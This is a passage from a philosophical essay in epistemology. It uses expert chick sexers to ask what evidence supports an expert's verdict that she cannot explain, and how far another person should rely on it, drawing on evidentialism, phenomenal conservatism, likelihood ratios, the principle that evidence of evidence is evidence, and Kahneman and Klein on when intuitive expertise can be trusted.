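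Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, describe a similar pair, an expert birdwatcher and a novice who both get a good look at a woodpecker. They stipulate that the bird looks exactly the same to both. The expert knows what woodpeckers look like and the novice doesn't, so the expert has more evidence. This is easy to accept because the expert could point to the bill, but the sexer of the legend has nothing to point to. Her evidence might be the look of the bead, the chick's seeming male to her, or her inclination to say "male" together with her record. Or her skill might be an ability to use evidence that she and the visitor share, rather than evidence itself.

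### The look of the bead

The simplest answer is that the sexer's evidence is the visible shape of the bead, even though she cannot describe it. Nobody can describe green to a person who has never seen it, yet the look of a lawn is excellent evidence that something green is there. Feldman and Conee use experience of this kind to separate ordinary perception from clairvoyance. They think that Norman, the clairvoyant, has no evidence for his belief about the President if it does not rest on any conscious experience. The sexer does have a conscious experience, because she sees the bead.

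Gilbert Ryle put a puzzle to A. J. Ayer about someone who glances at a hen with 48 speckles on its near side. Every speckle is in plain view, but the viewer is not justified in believing that there are 48. If there had been three, the viewer would have been justified in believing that there were three. Futility Closet's *Certainty* (2024) quotes Roderick Chisholm, who wrote about the puzzle in 1942. Chisholm thought the trouble was that people cannot reliably judge what they notice, not that they fail to notice some of the speckles.

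The speckled hen example shows that having a detail in view is not enough to justify a belief about it. Philosophers disagree about why. Ayer held that the visual impression has no definite number of speckles until someone counts them. Munton, in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, argues that vision often picks up a general property without the specific details, so a person can see that a hen has many speckles without seeing how many. Fantl and Howell (2019), in *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens*, draw the smaller lesson that people cannot be certain of their reports about their own experience.

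If Munton is right, the visitor may see a small, cluttered surface without seeing the convex shape on it. That would explain why Biederman found nothing in the pictures for so long. It would also mean that the expert's experience differs from the visitor's, which is what an evidentialist needs. Feldman and Conee suggest something similar in reply to Ernest Sosa, who pointed out that most people can identify a triangle at a glance but not a figure with 23 sides. They say that someone who could identify the 23-sided figure might have an experience with a quality that other people's lacks, which they call "recognition" and count as evidence.

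But a visitor who saw that the bead was round would still have no reason to say "male" rather than "female" unless they knew that round beads belong to males. Biederman and Shiffrar used an instruction sheet to teach novices both where to find the shape and which sex it indicated, so their results cannot show how much each piece of information helped.

An evidentialist can add a belief that links the look to the judgement. Feldman and Conee suggest that the birdwatcher believes something like "any bird that looks like that is a woodpecker". The sexer can also think "chicks that look like that are male" while looking at one. This seems to be the best version of the evidentialist's answer, because it gives her two pieces of evidence, the look and a generalisation from her training, without requiring her to describe the look.

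It is less clear what supports the generalisation. The sexer formed it from thousands of birds she can no longer recall. *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (Perrine 2018) reviews two accounts of which evidence a person has. Richard Feldman counted only what the person is currently thinking of. Kevin McCain also counts what the person is disposed to bring to mind when considering the question. He does not count everything in memory, because of cases like Sara's. Sara could recover a memory of rain on a particular day when she was three, but only after years of therapy, and McCain thinks she is not now justified in believing that it rained. By his standard, most of the birds the sexer trained on are no longer part of her evidence, but the generalisation is, provided it would come to mind if she thought about the question. Perrine thinks both accounts fail, so evidentialists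 have no agreed way to settle the matter.

Experts may also not use a generalisation at all. In The Brains Blog's *Forming Impressions*, Elijah Chudnoff holds that experts cannot talk novices into perceiving things as experts do. The instruction sheet need not be a counterexample, because the novices who read it may have seen a round shape and worked out that the chick was male, while to the professionals the chick simply looked male.

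### The chick's seeming male

If the chick simply looks male to the expert, that may be all the evidence she needs. Phenomenal conservatives think it reasonable to assume that things are as they seem until one has reasons for doubt, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*. A seeming is a mental state in which something appears to be the case. Michael Huemer, the view's best-known defender, argues in Fake Nous' *Evidence Is Seemings* that all justification comes from seemings, including those of the senses, memory and intuition. The chick seems male to the expert but does not seem to be either sex to the visitor. Because the expert's seeming is already about the chick's sex, no generalisation has to connect the two.

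Huemer's main argument is that if something besides appearances affected justification, a person could have two beliefs that seemed to her equally correct, reliable and free from objections, although only one was justified. She would have to keep one and give up the other for no reason she could see. Huemer thinks this could not be rational.

However, something can seem true for bad reasons. Peter Markie describes two prospectors, Gus and Virgil, who look at the same rock. It looks like gold to Gus because of his long experience, and to Virgil because of wishful thinking. Most people would say that only Gus is justified. In a similar case, where an irrational belief that a person has since forgotten affects how things seem to them, Huemer accepts that the person is justified. He compares this with a man who irrationally takes a dog for a cat and writes in his diary that he stroked a black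 cat. Ten years later, having forgotten the episode, the man reads the entry and believes it, which is perfectly sensible even though the entry came from an irrational mistake.

The diary example is easier to accept than Virgil's, because people have good reasons to trust their own diaries. In a hatchery, however, the two sides would rarely disagree, because a beginner normally knows she is a beginner and so has reason to doubt how chicks seem to her. On Huemer's view, she would have the same justification as the expert only if she had no idea how inexperienced she was.

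McCain and Moretti argue that a seeming can no longer justify a belief by itself once the person becomes aware of having it. This is plausible for the sexer. When she notices that the chick seems male to her, she can ask why that should mean it is male, and the natural answer is that she is usually right.

Other philosophers deny that seemings are evidence. Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, points out that if evidence were a matter of how things seem to a person, a consistent and blinkered Holocaust denier could have plenty of it, when in fact he has none. Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows. *Evidence and Inference* reaches the same conclusion by defining evidence as whatever allows people to make inferences that extend their knowledge.

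On Williamson's view, a sexer who knows that a chick is male has that fact as evidence, and can use it to infer that the bird will never lay. If she is wrong, she has no such evidence, however sure she feels. When the professionals mistook a hollow bead for a convex one in a photograph, their evidence was at most that it looked a certain way. Their evidence may have included the fact that a chick was male when they correctly identified an ordinary male, although the two cases could have felt the same to them.

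This explains what a sexer may do with a verdict she knows, but not how she came to know it. Whether she has this evidence depends on whether she knows the chick's sex, so the view does not settle the disagreement about the trainee who is unaware of her own accuracy. The view also requires all evidence to consist of propositions, things that can be true or false. Logins (2013) disputes this requirement in *On Williamson's Account of Propositional Evidence*, but it poses little problem for the sexer. The look of a bead is not a proposition, but she can know the proposition that the bead looks that way.

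### Her inclination and her record

A chick sexer who knows her track record can reason from her own inclination to say "male" to the conclusion that the chick is male, and internalists accept this argument. In *Experience, plausibility, and evidence*, Poston (2024) defends a general principle that would require something like this. He holds that an experience justifies a belief only if the person has independent grounds that make it plausible that experiences of that type reliably indicate whether the belief is true. By "plausible" he means only that the probability is not low.

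In one of his examples, someone glimpses a yellow bird in the eastern United States, where there are 10 to 15 yellow cardinals and about a million American goldfinches for each of them. That person has hardly any reason to think the bird is a cardinal, unless he knows something that makes a cardinal likely in that spot. Chick sexers do not have this problem, since about half of all chicks are male.

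Amia Srinivasan describes a case closer to the sexer's. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner with a friend's family and comes away convinced that the friend's father is racist, though she cannot recall anything he did that would show it. He is racist, and she unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks Nour knows that he is racist. Poston thinks she is justified if she has had such convictions before and later found that they were right, but not if she has no such experience and knows nothing about how people betray racist attitudes.

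Critics object that Poston's principle demands too much of children. A boy who looks outside and sees his dog knows that it is in the yard, but he could not argue that his eyesight is reliable. Poston replies that the boy believes his eyes help him to find things and remembers being right before. This reply is more convincing for a boy of five than for a baby. The objection doesn't matter much for the chick sexer, though, because even Michael Bergmann, who denies that all perception needs independent support, accepts that learned responses such as a birdwatcher's identifications need it.

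A more serious problem is that the sexer's record seems to leave out the chick. If her evidence were only her record and her verdict, a manager who knew her record and heard her say "male" would have the same evidence without looking at the bird. But she can often judge the chance that she is right better than he can, because common types of bead are easier to judge than rare ones. She should be more confident than her average accuracy suggests when she can tell that a bead is typical, and less confident when it is odd. A defender of the record could reply that she needs a more detailed one, showing how often she is right about beads that strike her as typical. But hatcheries do not usually keep such records, and until she has one, the look of the bead gives her information that her average does not.

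### A competence that is not evidence

The remaining answer is that the expert and the visitor may have the same evidence, but only the expert has the competence to use it. Kearl's (2023) *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* begins with two birdwatchers, Ed and Neil, who hear the same song in the brush. Both recognise that it sounds like the song of a predatory bird. Neil, a novice, infers that the bird is predatory. Ed, an expert, infers only that it is either predatory or a mimic. Both are reasonable, since it has never occurred to Neil that there might be mimics. Ed's competence seems to have changed what he is justified in inferring, in this case by making him more cautious.

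Evidentialists reply that Ed has more evidence. He knows that a song like this comes from either a predator or a mimic, and Neil does not. Kearl accepts this explanation and even grants that much expertise consists of such "linking" evidence, which connects what a person observes to a conclusion.

Kearl denies that all competence can be like this. People acquire most skills by using other skills, but some must come first. Nobody learns to generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones by reasoning, because learning from experience already requires that ability. He calls such competences basic.

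To show that basic competences are not linking evidence, he imagines three people who each watch someone draw 99 black balls from an urn of 100. Each concludes that the last ball is black.

- Larry also justifiably believes that 99 black balls make a black hundredth ball probable.
- Moe's most trusted colleagues have told him, wrongly, that they do not. He believes his colleagues but draws the conclusion anyway.
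- Curly accepts the same link as Larry. But his colleagues have told him, also wrongly, that the 99 balls and the link together do not make the conclusion probable, and he believes them.

If competence at this kind of reasoning consisted of linking evidence, Moe would have lost his competence when he believed his colleagues, and nothing would count in favour of his conclusion. Kearl thinks something does, because Moe has responded correctly to the 99 balls, even though he is not fully rational in going against his own view of the evidence. Kearl compares him with Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that morality requires him to turn Jim in.

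Curly's case leads to a regress. If his doubt matters, he needs a further belief about evidence to answer it. His colleagues could cast doubt on that belief too, so he would need another, without end. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue about the same regress, Achilles tries to get a Tortoise to accept a conclusion by adding a premise that the conclusion follows from the others, then a premise that it follows from all of those, and so on. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and the ability to do this cannot be one more premise.

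An evidentialist could avoid the regress by counting the ability itself as evidence. Kearl calls this "idle" evidence, because the 99 black balls, not the ability to generalise from them, make it likelier that the last ball is black. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* also excludes abilities from a person's evidence, because an ability helps her get information but does not convey any by itself. Kearl concludes that basic competence guides how people use evidence but is not itself evidence.

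The best evidentialist reply combines two points Feldman and Conee had already made. In 2001, they allowed that some connections may be so basic that nobody needs evidence for them. For example, a person justified in believing two things together may simply be justified in believing each. If the step from 99 black balls to the hundredth is also basic, the regress never starts. In 1985, they argued that a belief can fit a person's evidence even if he is unable to form it, just as a teacher can set a standard for an A that most students cannot reach. Someone who could not generalise at all would therefore still have good evidence that the hundredth ball was black, even though he could not use it.

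On this reply, competence affects whether a person's beliefs are "well-founded", but not what her evidence justifies. A well-founded belief, in Feldman and Conee's sense, is a justified belief that she holds because of evidence that supports it. The reply also deals with Moe's case. The balls support his conclusion and his colleagues' testimony counts against it, which is enough to explain why he seems partly right.

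An example of Alvin Goldman's, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises a problem for this reply. A detective has gathered facts that make it overwhelmingly likely that Jones committed a crime, but the statistical argument connecting them to Jones's guilt is too complex for him to follow. He does not seem justified in believing Jones guilty. An evidentialist can say that this connection is not basic, so the detective needs evidence for it. But the obvious difference between this connection and the one about the balls is that ordinary people can see the one about the balls, which is a difference in ability.

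Kearl's argument therefore works against evidentialists who demand linking evidence for every inference, and it leaves other evidentialists with something to explain. Feldman and Conee do not seem very worried. In a note, they describe a view on which inferential skill is a mental difference between people but not a difference in their evidence, and they say internalists need not choose between this view and their own.

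The argument proves less about the chicken sexer than it may seem to. Her skill is not basic, because she learned it by practising and being corrected. Kearl's concession about Ed could also apply to her, if "chicks that look like that are male" counts as linking evidence.

### Where the answers disagree

All four answers imply that an expert who knows her record is justified and that a visitor who is guessing is not. They differ on less typical cases. In the table, the trainee and the beginner have no reason to doubt themselves.

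| | Look and learned link | Seeming | Inclination and record | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate trainee who does not know how accurate she is | Justified | Justified | Not justified | Justified |
| Beginner to whom the chick seems male through wishful thinking | Not justified | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |

These disagreements are about what someone should believe. If a chick sexer's evidence is her record, the trainee should suspend judgement until she sees her tallies. If the evidence is how the chick seems to her, the wishful beginner may believe that the chick is male. Nobody thinks a manager who knows about the beginner's wishful thinking should rely on her.

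The look of the bead and the competence to read it give the same results in both rows, and here the dispute is mostly about the word "evidence". For example, suppose that half of all chicks have a bead that looks round, and that the expert assigns a probability of 0.495 to a chick being male and having a round bead. She divides 0.495 by 0.5 to get a probability of 0.99 that a round-beaded chick is male. The visitor thinks the bead's shape has nothing to do with sex, so he assigns the combination a probability of 0.25 and divides by 0.5 to get 0.5.

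The expert and the visitor could agree on everything they see and still reasonably reach different conclusions. Kearl notes that Bayesians, who describe rational belief in terms of probabilities, treat numbers like 0.99 as a person's standards for weighing evidence, not as more evidence. An evidentialist would say that what the expert has learned about chicks is itself evidence, which the visitor doesn't have. On both views, the expert should be 99% confident.

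Kearl denies that his dispute with evidentialists is merely about a word. He says that evidence can make a belief more or less justified, make it more resilient or serve as its basis, and that basic competence does none of these things. He is right that a reason differs from the ability to use one. But Feldman and Conee can draw the same distinction by separating what a person's evidence supports from what she believes because of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) suggests that philosophers disagree so widely about what evidence is because they expect the concept to serve several roles. Choosing between Kearl's usage and Feldman and Conee's would not change how a chick sexer sorts chicks or how confident she is.

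If the chick sexer accepts several of these answers at once, she could count the same evidence more than once. The bead looks a certain way to her, so the chick seems male, so she is inclined to say "male". These are steps in one process, and treating them as three separate pieces of evidence would make her far too confident.

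## How far should an unexplained verdict change someone else's mind?

A hatchery manager who has not seen the bead can still use a chick sexer's verdict as he would an instrument reading. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) calls this treating a person as a thermometer. How far the verdict should change his mind depends on how reliable she is and what he already believed about the chick.

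### How much one verdict is worth

A chick sexer's verdict is strong evidence if she is much more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely she is to give it. Suppose she is 98% accurate on both sexes. She says "male" for 98% of males and, by mistake, for 2% of females, so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 98 divided by 2, or 49.

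The manager multiplies his earlier odds that the chick was male by this number, 49. In an ordinary batch, half the chicks are male, so the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 49 to 1, a probability of 98%. If a trainee has already removed most of the males from the box, so that only one chick in ten is male, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%.

Counting birds gives the same answer. In a box of 1,000 chicks with 100 males, the sexer would say "male" for 98 of the males and 18 of the 900 females, so 98 of her 116 "male" verdicts would be right. She is as skilled as before, but there are now many more females for her to misjudge.

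The calculation works only if she has not already allowed for the odds. If she leaned towards "female" in hard cases because she knew the box was mostly female, the manager would be counting that fact twice. The professionals Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed avoided this problem by judging each chick on its own.

The ratio falls quickly as accuracy falls. At 72%, the professionals' accuracy on photographs, it is only about 2.6. In the box with one male in ten, a verdict of "male" from someone that accurate would raise the probability that the chick is male to just 22%, so the manager should still bet on "female".

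One of a sexer's verdicts can also be stronger evidence than the other, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Some sexers called doubtful chicks male because nobody would check them. Suppose such a sexer gets 99% of males right but 97% of females. She is 98% accurate overall in an ordinary batch, but her "male" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 33 and her "female" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 97.

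An unreliable person's verdict can still be useful evidence. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, discusses Andy Egan and Adam Elga's example of a driver, AE, who usually takes the wrong road, even when he remembers his bad record and tries to correct for it. If AE is right 20% of the time, his saying "left" has a likelihood ratio of a quarter, and his passenger should favour the road on the right. AE cannot correct his own verdict in this way, because his verdicts tend to be wrong even after he corrects them.

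### How much a short record shows

A manager usually has to estimate a sexer's accuracy from verdicts that someone has checked. Suppose a new sexer has judged twenty chicks and got them all right. The manager still shouldn't be certain of her next verdict, because twenty correct verdicts don't show that she never makes mistakes. How confident he should be depends on what he believed before the test.

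A simple assumption is that he began with a uniform prior, meaning he thought every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the accuracy he should expect by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, so twenty out of twenty becomes 21/22, or about 95%. The chance of an error is 1/22, so her next verdict has a ratio of 21. On this assumption, she would need 48 correct verdicts in a row before her next one counted as much as that of the sexer with a ratio of 49.

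The uniform prior is unrealistic because it makes a sexer who gets nine chicks in ten wrong as likely as one who gets nine in ten right. But a short record leaves much the same doubt under more realistic priors. After twenty correct verdicts in a row, the manager can be almost sure that the sexer is not guessing, but he knows much less about how accurate she is. A sexer who is 95% accurate would get twenty in a row 36% of the time, and one who is 99% accurate would do so 82% of the time. The test barely distinguishes them, even though a single verdict has a likelihood ratio of 19 if it comes from the first and 99 if it comes from the second.

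A test of twenty chicks is also too short to include many rare types. In the counts that Biederman and Shiffrar used, one pair of male types made up 0.58% of males. A sexer who misjudged every chick of those two types could still pass most twenty-chick tests.

### When two sexers agree

If the manager is still unsure, he can ask a second sexer who is also 98% accurate. Suppose both say "male". If their errors are independent, so that one sexer's mistake on a chick of a given sex doesn't make the other's more likely, the manager can multiply the ratios to get 49 × 49 = 2,401. If they always make the same mistakes, the second sexer would always agree with the first, so the ratio stays at 49.

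Most pairs of experts fall in between, and even a moderate overlap in their mistakes makes the second opinion much weaker evidence. Suppose that half of each sexer's mistakes are ones the other makes too. Both then say "male" for 97% of males and 1% of females, a ratio of 97. The second opinion only about doubles the strength of the evidence, whereas independent errors would have multiplied it by 49.

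| Who says "male" | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a male if half the chicks are male | If one in ten is male |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sexer, 72% accurate | 2.6 | 72% | 22% |
| One sexer with 20 correct out of 20 | 21 | 95% | 70% |
| One sexer, 98% accurate | 49 | 98% | 84% |
| Two such sexers who share half their errors | 97 | 99% | 92% |
| Two such sexers with independent errors | 2,401 | 99.96% | 99.6% |

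Real chick sexers do share mistakes. In the 1987 study, a misleading camera angle led all five professionals to call the same female a male. If each had a 28% chance of getting any picture wrong, independently of the others, all five would miss a given picture about once in 580 times. A manager who treated their verdicts as independent would have multiplied together five odds of about 2.6 to 1, and concluded that the odds were about 112 to 1 in favour of a male.

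The trainee's box may have a similar problem. The males he left behind are probably the ones that look most like females, which everyone finds hard to sex. A sexer who is 98% accurate on ordinary chicks may do worse on them, so 84% is probably a little too high.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warned novices against simply siding with the larger group when experts disagree. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that this is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman relied on a principle about non-independence that is not true in general. A general principle would be hard to find. A colleague who repeated everything the sexer said would add no evidence, but one who repeated it except when he noticed an obvious mistake would add some, because his agreement would show that he had not noticed one.

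### What an explanation would add

The manager can make these calculations without knowing how the sexer reaches her verdicts, but an explanation would help him choose the right numbers. If she tells him, correctly, that she goes by whether the bead is round, he can work out where her skill is likely to fail.

The professionals never misjudged photographs of the most common types of bead, which account for about 64% of males and 57% of females. Their expected score on an ordinary flock was 84%, so they were right only about 60% of the time on the other types. A manager who knew only the 84% would give every verdict a likelihood ratio of about 5. If he also knew about the bead, he could treat a verdict on a plainly round one as nearly certain and a verdict on an unusual one as little better than a guess.

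An explanation would also help him avoid counting the same evidence twice. If both of his sexers judge by the shape of the bead, both will probably misjudge a bead with a misleading shape. He would do better to ask someone who tests the tissue with a fingertip.

A manager who knew the cue could also notice when it was missing or faked. If droppings covered the bead, he would know that the sexer had nothing to go on, however confident she sounded. If a dishonest seller sent photographs taken from an angle that made hollow beads look round, he could ask for another angle. A manager who knew only the sexer's record would have no reason to suspect anything.

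These advantages depend on the explanation being true. If sexers who worked by sight told the manager that they worked by smell, he would worry about their colds and neglect the lighting.

### When the verdict adds nothing

If the manager learns to read beads as well as the sexer does, he may no longer need her verdict. Philosophers call this screening off. One fact screens off another if the second would be evidence on its own, but its presence or absence no longer matters once the first is known. Weatherson gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The prints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there when the crime happened, the prints make no further difference.

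Suppose 98% of males and 2% of females have a round bead, and the sexer says "male" exactly when the bead is round. A manager who sees a round bead has evidence for "male" with a likelihood ratio of 49. If he then hears her say "male", the ratio is still 49, because he could have predicted what she would say. Multiplying by 49 again would count the same evidence twice, as would treating two sexers who always err together as independent.

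Her verdict remains useful to him if he reads the bump less well than she does, or if she uses something he has missed. By Bosk's figures, about 80% of males and 40% of females have a bump that looks male, so a quick look at the bump gives a likelihood ratio of only 2. An expert who also watches whether the bump fades has much better evidence, and he gets some of it through her verdict.

The manager can find out whether she is using information he lacks, even if she cannot tell him what it is. He can collect chicks whose beads look the same to him, record her verdicts and then have the birds checked. If her verdicts match the chicks' sex more often than chance would explain, she has such information. If they don't, he may already see everything she sees, or he may not have tested enough chicks.

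### Is evidence of evidence evidence?

A manager who has not seen the bead might naturally reason that the sexer must have seen something that indicates a male, and that this gives him a reason to believe the chick is male. Richard Feldman's slogan for the general idea is "evidence of evidence is evidence". If the slogan were always true, the manager could trust an unexplained verdict to some degree just because it showed that the sexer had evidence.

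Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, gives a counterexample to the principle that evidence of evidence for a claim is itself evidence for that claim. Here, evidence for a claim is anything that makes it more probable. Someone draws a card from an ordinary pack, and John knows which card it is. Jim learns only that it is black. This doubles the probability that John knows it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, and knowing that would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. But Jim has no more reason than before to think it is an ace, because the probability was 4/52 and is now 2/26, both of which equal 1/13.

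Feldman later proposed a weaker principle. If someone has evidence that another person has evidence for a claim, then he himself has some evidence for it, though perhaps not the same evidence he started with. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, show that this principle is always true but conveys very little. When Jim learns that the card is black, he also learns that it is not the jack of hearts, and that fact alone makes an ace slightly more likely. Almost any information implies a fact like this, whether or not anyone else has evidence.

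The card example still works when it concerns whether John has any conclusive evidence for an ace, rather than one particular piece of evidence. In the original version, learning that the card is black makes it more likely that John has seen the ace of spades, but no more likely that he has seen an ace. In *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, Roche changes the story so that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black then makes it more likely that John has conclusive evidence for an ace, but the probability of an ace is still 1/13.

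Roche also gives conditions under which the slogan holds. The clue that someone has evidence must make it more likely that she has it, and her having it must make the claim more likely. Once we know whether she has the evidence, the clue must not make the claim less likely. The card example fails the last condition. If the card is not the ace of spades, the chance that it is an ace is 3 in 51, but learning that it is black lowers that chance to 1 in 25. Overall, learning that the card is black makes the ace of spades more likely and the other three aces, taken together, less likely, and these effects cancel out.

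An honest chick sexer's verdict normally meets Roche's condition. Her saying "male" makes it more likely that she saw a round bead, and a round bead makes it more likely that the chick is male. Whether or not the bead was round, her saying "male" does not count against the chick being male. A dealer's verdict might fail the condition if he said "female" most firmly when he didn't know the chick's sex and had too many males to sell.

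In *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, Tal and Comesaña propose a less demanding condition. They point out that a clue can fail Roche's condition and still be good evidence. If Jim learns that the card is either the ace of spades or the jack of clubs, the probability of an ace rises to a half, yet the clue rules out an ace if the card is not the ace of spades. They suggest asking whether any evidence for the claim exists, regardless of who has it, and requiring only that the clue not defeat the support that the existence of this evidence gives the claim.

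McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, refutes this proposal with a lottery machine that releases one of five balls, V, W, X, Y and Z, with probabilities of 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 2/8 and 3/8. The claim is that V or W will come out, which has a probability of 1/4. Strong evidence here means a true statement that would make the claim at least two-thirds probable. There is such a statement if V, W or X comes out, namely "it is V, W or X", but there is none if Y or Z comes out. Someone now learns that the ball is W, X or Y. This clue raises the probability that there is strong evidence for the claim from 3/8 to 1/2. It does not defeat the support that the existence of strong evidence gives the claim, because also learning that such evidence exists would raise the claim's probability to 1/2. But the clue by itself leaves that probability at 1/4.

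These examples should worry someone who hopes to rely on the sexer's verdict without checking her record more than they worry the manager. The manager can calculate directly from her record how often she says "male" for males and for females, so he doesn't need a general principle about evidence of evidence.

Biro and Lampert, in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*, object to the slogan for a different reason. They say that a person's belief shows only that she takes herself to have evidence, which may be misleading. If a respected colleague announced that Lyndon Johnson was behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy, they would doubt him until they heard his evidence. They accept that it is often sensible to defer to an expert, but deny that her opinion is itself evidence for what she believes. In their view, a person has evidence only if she knows what it is and sees how it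 supports the claim.

The colleague's announcement is unconvincing partly because the claim was improbable to begin with and partly because he has no record of being right about assassinations. Neither is true of a professional sexer who calls a chick male. Biro and Lampert also say that if someone has good evidence for a claim, the truth of the claim explains why he has it. A sexer's verdict seems to meet this condition, since she usually says "male" because the chick is male and its bead looks male. They would reply that the manager has his evidence only because she spoke. But he also has a thermometer reading only because the instrument displayed it, and few people would deny that the reading is evidence of the temperature. Even if Biro and Lampert prefer to call the verdict a reason to defer rather than evidence, the manager should still be 98% confident that the chick is male.

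### Does a judgement replace its evidence?

The sexer herself has seen the bead and also knows that she judged the chick male. She should not count both as evidence, since the look of the bead led to the judgement. Weatherson considers the idea that her judgement screens off the bead, so that once she has judged, she should rely only on the fact that a sexer with her record said "male". This would let her treat her verdict just as the manager does. He notes that letting the bead screen off her judgement would avoid double counting equally well.

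Weatherson rejects the idea that judgements screen off their evidence, meaning that the evidence no longer counts once the judgement is taken into account. In one of his examples, a doctor named Helen has been on duty for twelve hours. Doctors at that stage of a shift tend to be too cautious. Helen isn't, but she has no reason to think she is an exception. She concludes from a patient's symptoms that a drug would probably help, although it could do harm and further tests would settle the matter. If her judgement replaced the symptoms as evidence, she could reason that since an overcautious doctor thinks the drug is probably right, it is very probably right, and skip the tests. Weatherson calls this terrible medical practice.

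The example is not decisive, because Helen's duty to run the tests might not depend on how confident she ought to be. Weatherson himself says doctors may have to meet special standards before they act. He uses this to explain why a doctor who has been awake for 36 hours should recheck a prescription even if the doctor should still believe it is correct.

His other main argument is that the idea leads to a regress. If Helen's judgement replaces the symptoms as her evidence, she can make a new judgement based on the old one. The new judgement should then replace the old one, and so on until she has no evidence left. A defender could say that a rational person makes only judgements that she would make again after taking account of having made them. Weatherson replies with the example of a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. On Weatherson's formula, the fan should be 73%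 confident when he finds himself 75% confident. Applying the formula again would lower his confidence to about 71%, and further repetition would keep moving it towards 50%. Only 0%, 50% and 100% need no correction, but none of these is the right level of confidence when the home team is much stronger and he should be fairly confident, but not certain, that it will win.

The regress could also stop after one step, so that the judgement replaces the evidence and nothing replaces the judgement. Weatherson sees no good reason to stop there rather than at the evidence itself. Someone who knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit should believe that it holds four pieces of fruit, even if she sometimes gets simple sums wrong.

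This argument is strongest when the evidence plainly settles the question, as it does with the fruit. An odd bead is less clear, and the sexer may have to consider how often she has been right about beads like it. But she would still lose information if she forgot how the bead looked as soon as she said "male", whereas the manager, who never saw it, loses none by relying on her verdict.

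## When does an unexplained judgement deserve trust?

A hatchery manager can rely on a chick sexer's judgement because someone has checked thousands of her earlier ones. People who get an unexplained judgement from another kind of expert seldom have such a record. They often go by how sure the expert sounds and how long she has been in the job, but neither is good evidence of skill.

In the 1950s Daniel Kahneman, then a psychologist in the Israeli army, assessed candidates for officer training. After field tests and an interview, he felt he knew each candidate and could tell how well the candidate would do. Figures from the training school showed that these assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt no less sure of them. He named this feeling the illusion of validity. The story appears in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Kahneman and Gary Klein. Klein had spent much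 of his career studying people with good intuitions, and the two had expected to disagree about most things.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that a correct intuition feels just like an incorrect one. A person's confidence depends largely on how consistent her information is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make her very sure. Long experience is not a much better guide. Baseball scouts had years to learn what makes a good player but still gave too much weight to how players looked. Philip Tetlock followed highly educated political experts for fifteen years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers.

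### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein suggest asking whether the expert could have learned the skill, and they give two conditions for this. The expert's surroundings must contain cues that are regularly connected with what she is judging, even if she cannot say what they are. She must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

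Fire commanders plausibly meet both conditions. A building that is about to collapse very probably gives some sign of it, and a commander who has fought many fires has often seen what follows such signs. A stock picker fails the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and the price would have gone up. There is therefore hardly anything for him to learn, however long he works. Some stock pickers will still have runs of luck and mistake them for skill.

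Neonatal intensive care nurses are the example closest to the chicken sexer. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but they could not describe how until skilled interviewers helped them. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter questioned them closely about particular babies and drew out a range of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and new nurses now learn the cues from a training programme.

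Feedback can also mislead when a judgement influences the outcome that is supposed to test it. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, but anyone who looked only at his track record would have thought him a superb diagnostician.

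The same person can meet the conditions for one part of a job and fail them for another. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with rain than with hail. Chicken sexers get excellent feedback on the common types of bead, far less on rare types, and usually none on the doubtful birds they call male. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether an expert is trustworthy without saying on which task.

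The two conditions are more useful for ruling skill out than for showing that someone has it. Even when both are met, a particular fire commander may have learned little from his fires. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, who might say that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. Colleagues see results, but they may also be impressed by confidence. Tetlock scored his experts' forecasts against what happened, which is firmer evidence. Establishing that one person has the skill requires testing that person, as error-rate studies of forensic examiners have done.

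### Clinicians against formulas

Even a skilled judge may be less accurate than a simple formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared simple statistical formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at forecasting such things as whether students would do well or offenders would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

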